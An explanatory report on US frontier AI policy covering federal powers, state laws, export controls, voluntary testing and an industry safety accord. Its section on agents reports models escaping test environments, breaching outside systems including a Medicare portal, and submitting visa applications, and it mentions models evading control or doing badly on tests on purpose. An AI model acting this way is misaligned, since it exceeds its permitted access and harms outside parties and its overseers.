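# United States policy on frontier AI safety: federal action, state laws and chip export controls

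## Who can regulate frontier AI in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Presidents have dealt with these models through executive orders and agreements with the companies that build them. Some states have passed their own laws, and the Commerce Department controls exports of the chips that run the models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with binding rules coming from the states and from the regulators of particular industries. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, regulates software that reads medical scans, but a general-purpose model has no federal regulator of its own. Constitutional and administrative law, nearly all of it much older than AI, mostly determines who may regulate such a model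 and how.

### Frontier models, training compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families all include some. The definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing by the research staff of Congress, is much the same: the most advanced of the models that developers train on large datasets and that can serve many applications. (Since 29 September 2026 federal agencies have had instructions to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The phrase implies no level of capability.)

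Lawmakers have often turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a legal test for frontier AI. "Most capable of its time" is a poor legal test because the answer changes with every release and a company cannot easily apply it to itself. American laws and bills usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts by multiplying six by the number of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data takes about 10^26 operations to train.

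The case for regulating models by the number of operations used to train them rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve predictably with more training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls a compute threshold a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and each step loses some accuracy. For that reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a filter for further scrutiny and warns against feeding it directly into high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found regulators increasingly relying on such thresholds while critics already warned that the numbers could soon be obsolete. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when American legislators first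 wrote that number into their texts, but at least one has since. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. In June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by their performance on classified tests of cyber capability instead.

Chips also matter to governments because training a frontier model takes so much compute that developers need large numbers of them. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a top AI chip in 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would take about 116 days.

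*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that four properties make AI chips a practical point of control. Large clusters of chips use so much power that they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips because they are physical objects. Officials can count them and measure their speed. And a handful of firms dominate the design of the chips, the machines that print them and the factories that make them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips at a port, but nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once they have been published.

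### Statutes, rules, orders and agreements

A federal statute has the greatest legal force after the Constitution. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. It can bind any company in the country, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

A federal agency can bind companies only where Congress has given it the power to do so, and power over one subject does not extend to related ones. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature, gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications but has no clear authority from Congress over the development of AI. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take public comments before adopting it, which takes months at least. They also answer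 to the White House, in some cases more than they used to. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, at will (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

An executive order is a written directive from the president, chiefly to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president authority to issue it. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, and President Biden's main order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Private parties often cannot enforce an order. According to the Federal Judicial Center, federal courts in the 1940s dismissed several lawsuits over extra wages that a 1942 order had promised to war workers. They did so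 because the order did not rest on authority from Congress and therefore did not count as federal law for the purpose of bringing the case.

A voluntary agreement has the least force, because a company that abandons one breaks no law. But a company may still find it hard to refuse officials who buy its products and hold other powers over it. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations vetted by the White House. Lau and colleagues write that OpenAI had not planned this limit and adopted it at the White House's request.

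### What a president can order a company to do

The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because no statute or clause of the Constitution authorized the seizure. He had in effect tried to make law, which is the job of Congress.

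Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends a good deal on events. Richards notes that courts have used this scheme ever since, although Jackson thought it somewhat oversimplified.

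A president can direct federal agencies to test AI models, stop buying them, publish guidance or take a state to court. But an executive order alone gives him no evident power to make a private company get a licence before it releases a model, or to fine it for refusing, so he needs a statute to do either.

The federal government can regulate AI under statutes that do not mention it, and some older ones are broad. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first and allocate materials and facilities. Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods and technologies need an export licence.

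In June 2026 the federal government used both voluntary and compulsory measures. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

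The government did not publish its legal basis for the controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it was most likely the 2018 act, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without a draft or public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the responsible bureau, said the move had not needed a review by other agencies either. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible for the model's weights but much weaker for ordinary use over the internet, because it is far from clear that a foreigner who types a question into an American service has received an "export". The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members also doubted that the law already covered it. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Even without the power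 to license AI models, a president may therefore be able to switch one off for a fortnight under a generous reading of a trade statute.

### Washington and the states

States can regulate AI developers under the police power, their general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, whereas Congress and the president need a specific source for each power they use. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). State officials can also act under laws that weren't written for AI. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe.

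The main limit on the states is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, a June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

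Preemption can also be implied, in which case a court has to work out what Congress meant. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, describe the situations in which courts find it. Sometimes federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate in the same field. In other cases a state law conflicts with a federal one because no one could obey both. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent. A state law can also conflict with federal law by obstructing what Congress was trying to achieve. Most of the disagreement is over this kind of conflict, because judges differ on how freely they should infer a purpose that is not in the text. The Court has sometimes said that it presumes against preemption in areas the states have traditionally governed, but it has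 applied that presumption unevenly.

A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars them from asking for more. The Supreme Court has read federal car safety rules both ways. One rule let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic crash protection. In 2000 the Court treated it as a ceiling and blocked a state-law suit by an injured driver whose Honda had no airbag, because federal regulators had wanted a mix of devices on the road. Another rule let manufacturers choose between two types of rear seatbelt. In 2011 the Court treated that rule as a floor and allowed a state-law suit over a manufacturer's choice, because preserving the choice had not been an important federal aim. Neither outcome was obvious from the rules themselves, so Congress would do well to state whether any AI standard it sets is a floor or a ceiling.

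The president cannot displace state law by executive order. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It told federal officials to challenge such laws in court, look for grants they could withhold and draft a proposal for Congress. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order did not override state laws and could not have, although some headlines suggested that it had. Congress had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, with a Senate vote of 99 to 1, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

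Even where Congress has not acted, the Constitution also limits what states can do. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favour local firms over outsiders. A law that treats both alike is much more likely to survive, because under a 1970 precedent a challenger must show that its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Bullock reads a 2023 ruling on pork sales as making such challenges even harder.

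### The main bodies

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and helps to write the administration's AI proposals to Congress.
- The Commerce Department contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and until June 2025 was the AI Safety Institute.
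- The Justice Department represents the federal government in court and since January 2026 has had a task force for challenging state AI laws.
- Congress alone can create a national licensing system for AI models, or give an agency the power to run one.
- Governors sign or veto state bills and direct state agencies.
- State attorneys general enforce state law and can sue AI companies or the federal government.

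### Chronology

- 7 October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe AI.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
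- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary review of new models.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on two Anthropic models, and lifts them on 30 June.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of the Congress that takes office in January 2027.
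- November 2026: The Commerce Department issues a new rule on advanced chips.

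## The end of compulsory reporting to the federal government

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. By then the Commerce Department had sent out one survey and published one draft rule. Most of the planned system never started, so its critics and defenders were arguing largely about what it would have become.

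### What developers had to report

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects from civil rights to the government's own use of AI. Its requirements for developers are in section 4.2, which relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report.

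The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

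Nobody can apply that definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet, so the order relied on training compute until Commerce wrote a technical test. The threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because these models are much smaller than chatbots and would have fallen below the general threshold.

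The threshold for clusters was a speed of 10^20 operations a second, from machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them. That is the speed of about 100,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, which could complete 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events.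 Owners of computing clusters only had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order required companies to inform the government, but it did not clearly require them to run any of these tests, and it gave officials no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Under a separate emergency-powers statute, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers.

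### One survey and a draft rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at Stanford's Hoover Institution the same day. ChatGPT had surprised many people in Washington, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government* described the new reporting duty as a way to get "advance warning" of the next breakthrough. A White House fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project soon listed the compulsory reports among the order's achievements.

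In September 2024 BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reports rather than a single survey. Each quarter, a company would have to notify BIS if it planned to cross a threshold in the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company that had filed once would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report before it could stop.

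BIS also proposed changing the test for clusters by raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. Without that condition, it would have been harder to avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several sites. BIS proposed a separate survey for biological models.

Very few companies would have had to file. BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

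The public could comment until 11 October, but BIS did not finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal. The duty was much easier to end because the rule was not final. Repealing a final rule would normally have taken another draft and round of comments.

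### The AI Safety Institute

After Biden's order, the Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the developers.

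Later that year Biden gave the institute a larger role in national security. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* describes a framework under which Commerce would build a lasting capacity for "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" of frontier models.

Access to a model is in some ways better than a report about it, because government scientists can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. But the agreements covered only two companies and concerned models that were nearly ready for release. The government could not learn from them who planned to train which models over the next six months, and the institute had no legal power to make other companies join.

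### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) among many revocations, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears once in the text printed in the Federal Register (2025), in the title of Biden's order.

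Executive Order 14179 required three of the president's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that hindered the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. Until those changes were made, officials were to grant every exemption the law allowed. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

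The AI Safety Institute survived because it belonged to NIST and its agreements were voluntary, so neither needed Biden's order to continue. In early June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

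CAISI's tasks changed less than Lutnick's tone. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves less room for risks that nobody has demonstrated, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Its new tasks included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) later reported that the government had renegotiated them.

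### What the Action Plan dropped and what it kept

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) makes recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It does not by itself bind any company.

The White House offered no replacement for the reporting duty. It wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements for the same purpose. NIST was to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The decision whether to publish a model's weights would be "fundamentally up to the developer". Agencies were also to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, an idea Trump put into an executive order in December.

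Other parts of the Plan do address the dangers of frontier models. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It made CAISI responsible for testing models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) particularly welcomed this part but warned that the Plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

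The Plan also supports research into interpretability, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict. Biden's order had treated a model that evades human control as a danger to the public. The Plan does not list this danger among its national security risks, though research on controlling AI could still help with it.

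The White House was stricter on biology than on almost any other subject in the Plan. Any institution with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar molecules from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The Plan calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", the same argument that supporters of compulsory reporting made about frontier models.

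The White House also wanted tougher enforcement of chip export controls, although the administration had already abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports. It proposed checking the location of advanced chips to confirm that they were not in countries of concern, monitoring buyers more closely where the risk of diversion was high, and adding controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

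### Whether the reporting duty was lawful, costly or useful

Critics of Biden's order thought he had stretched a law about war production to cover a different problem. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, objected that worries about broad "societal harms" and "potential risks" had driven the order. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, expected attention to turn to whether a president could compel such disclosures.

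Biden had a stronger legal basis than Truman had with the steel mills, since he could point to a statute. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS regularly uses this power for surveys requested by the armed forces, NASA and other agencies, so it is not reserved for emergencies. Defenders could also note, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) did, that presidents had routinely used the act and that Trump had turned to it during the pandemic. Trump's use is a weaker precedent than it looks, because he used the act to control exports of medical goods and increase production of critical supplies, which is much closer to its original purpose than asking whether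 a model can copy itself.

BIS argued in its draft rule that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. This is a good reason to ask who is training a model and how securely, but a weaker one to ask for test results on biological weapons, which BIS said it needed partly to decide whether to invest more in the defence industry. Its usual surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances. A permanent quarterly duty also looks less like a study than a single survey does. No court ruled on any of this before Trump revoked the order, but the survey was probably lawful and the full quarterly system would have been easier to challenge.

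The complaint about burden is much weaker. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports would take all the companies combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two and a half employees, and described every company likely to be affected as a well-resourced technology firm. Even the White House wrote only that Biden's order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime. The fear of heavier requirements later was reasonable, since Commerce could change the thresholds and ask further questions. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to using computing thresholds at all. Collecting the information also created a security risk. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

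Defenders of the duty called it the government's only guaranteed source of information about training runs. They were legally right, because a company could decline to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute but could not lawfully ignore a survey under the Defense Production Act. In practice, the government received only one round of answers. The act keeps them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything new. The regular reports would have become more useful as training runs grew past 10^26 operations, but Trump ended the duty just before this growth began to matter.

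For the rest of 2025, no federal rule required a developer to tell the government that it was training a frontier model. The Action Plan called for the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect intelligence on frontier AI projects, but only foreign ones.

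## Voluntary model testing, the company accord and federal purchasing power

By the spring of 2026 the administration wanted to see frontier models before their release after all, because the models had become very good at finding ways into computer systems. Anthropic said that one of its models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model could also work out how to exploit them, which saves a hacker much of the time an attack takes.

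Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed the signing because he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). It is hard to tell what the calls achieved, because Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the order Trump signed on 2 June, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

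The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the administration's June directives with its hands-off policy of 2025. The change was fairly modest, though, because the June order lets officials request access to a model but not require it.

### How a model comes under review

Executive Order 14409 gave several departments 60 days to create a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary procedure for companies to submit their models. The Treasury leads the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI's main job is testing frontier models.

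The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) identified this as the order's main feature. The choice makes sense for a test of hacking ability, since few organizations know more about hacking. But the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. The order requires the government's access to be subject to rules on confidentiality, use and intellectual property, but it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer worried about its secrets would therefore need those protections in a separate agreement.

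A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer then choose some of those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The text does not address a developer that releases a model to the public without first sharing it with partners.

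The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Biden's reporting duty covered both dangers. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements with developers. Companies can easily estimate their training compute, but they can't tell in advance whether the order covers them because the test is secret. There are good reasons to keep it secret. Developers could train their models to do badly on a published test, and foreign governments could learn from it what worries the NSA.

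The order does not let officials block or delay a release. Section 3 says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but it does not rule out requiring them later. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later to force two Anthropic models offline.

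The scheme introduced a role for the NSA and a standard review period, but CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The law firm Ropes & Gray overlooks these agreements in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the scheme the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before deployment.

The order may do more for defence than for oversight. It directed the Treasury and others to set up a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs. In July the White House announced a group called Gold Eagle, which, according to Verdict, will share information about flaws found by advanced AI and organize joint responses. The order also seeks to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to AI tools that they could hardly afford alone. A voluntary scheme suits these aims because no developer wants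 its model linked to a theft from a community bank, but it is much less useful for overseeing a developer that does not want to be tested.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House kept the framework private even though it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not say who else had seen the draft or when companies would start using the framework. It invited industry staff to a meeting the next day.

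The framework's text appears not to have been published since. The reasons for keeping benchmarks secret do not apply to the rest of the document, which presumably explains how to submit a model and what happens to it. Without the text, outsiders do not know which models the NSA has designated, whether any company has declined, or whether a test has ever changed a release. Smaller developers are also at a disadvantage if they have to follow a procedure that three of their largest competitors helped shape.

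In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI put a limit on GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. This is still the best public evidence of federal influence over a release.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

Over the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

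In one of the OpenAI cases, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The June order would not have prevented Anthropic's four cases, which happened while the company was testing its models. The government's 30 days may not start until a model is nearly ready for outside partners, but a developer has to contain a model as soon as the model can act on its own, which may be months earlier.

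Criminal law is not much help either. The June order made it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions agents. But the main federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, so it is hard to apply to a break-in that nobody at the company intended.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which White House statements now list under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop large models. Trump also signed the order on the term "super intelligence" that day, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. The order did not change any company's duties.

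The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control over their frontier models and to meet regularly to work out common standards. The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

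| Layer | What the companies promised | First deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; cover cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models out of systems they should not enter | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Which abilities are too dangerous, and what a company must do when it finds one |
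| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What makes an auditor independent, when the audit must end and who may read it |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Which directors count as independent, and what follows if the company has broken its promises |

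Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The board committee should review compliance by the day those standards are due, so it may have little to review at its first meeting. The standards are also internal, so each company is free to write easy ones. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The largest gap is probably auditor independence. Each company chooses and pays its own AI auditor, much as companies do with their financial auditors. But American law bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and a national board inspects the firms' work, while AI auditors have no such rules or inspectors. The accord does not settle whether an auditor may also sell advice to the developer, how much access it must have, or whether the developer can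 dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

The fourth layer is only as effective as the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who try to overrule him.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Breaking it is not in itself illegal, but the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public promise as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the AI task force and so knows exactly what the companies promised. A lawsuit looks unlikely, however, because Trump can now dismiss the commission's members at will and has said that AI companies should police themselves.

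### The task force

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The proposed board may have become this task force, as no separate board appears to have followed.

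Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

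An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies, before its first official meeting, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

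A reporting system would fill a gap in the accord, which does not clearly commit companies to telling the government about incidents. But the task force did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account described in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. For now, the requirement to report safety incidents comes from state law.

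The task force now also discusses discoveries made by AI models. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What an outside reviewer can find

An October 2026 review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what the accord's auditors might achieve. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims the company did not intend) was low. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic was right.

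METR judged the risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reasoning becomes weaker as models become more capable. An audit report that took a year to produce would describe models that the company had probably replaced.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review can therefore correct a company's account of itself, but only if the reviewer sees more than the public does.

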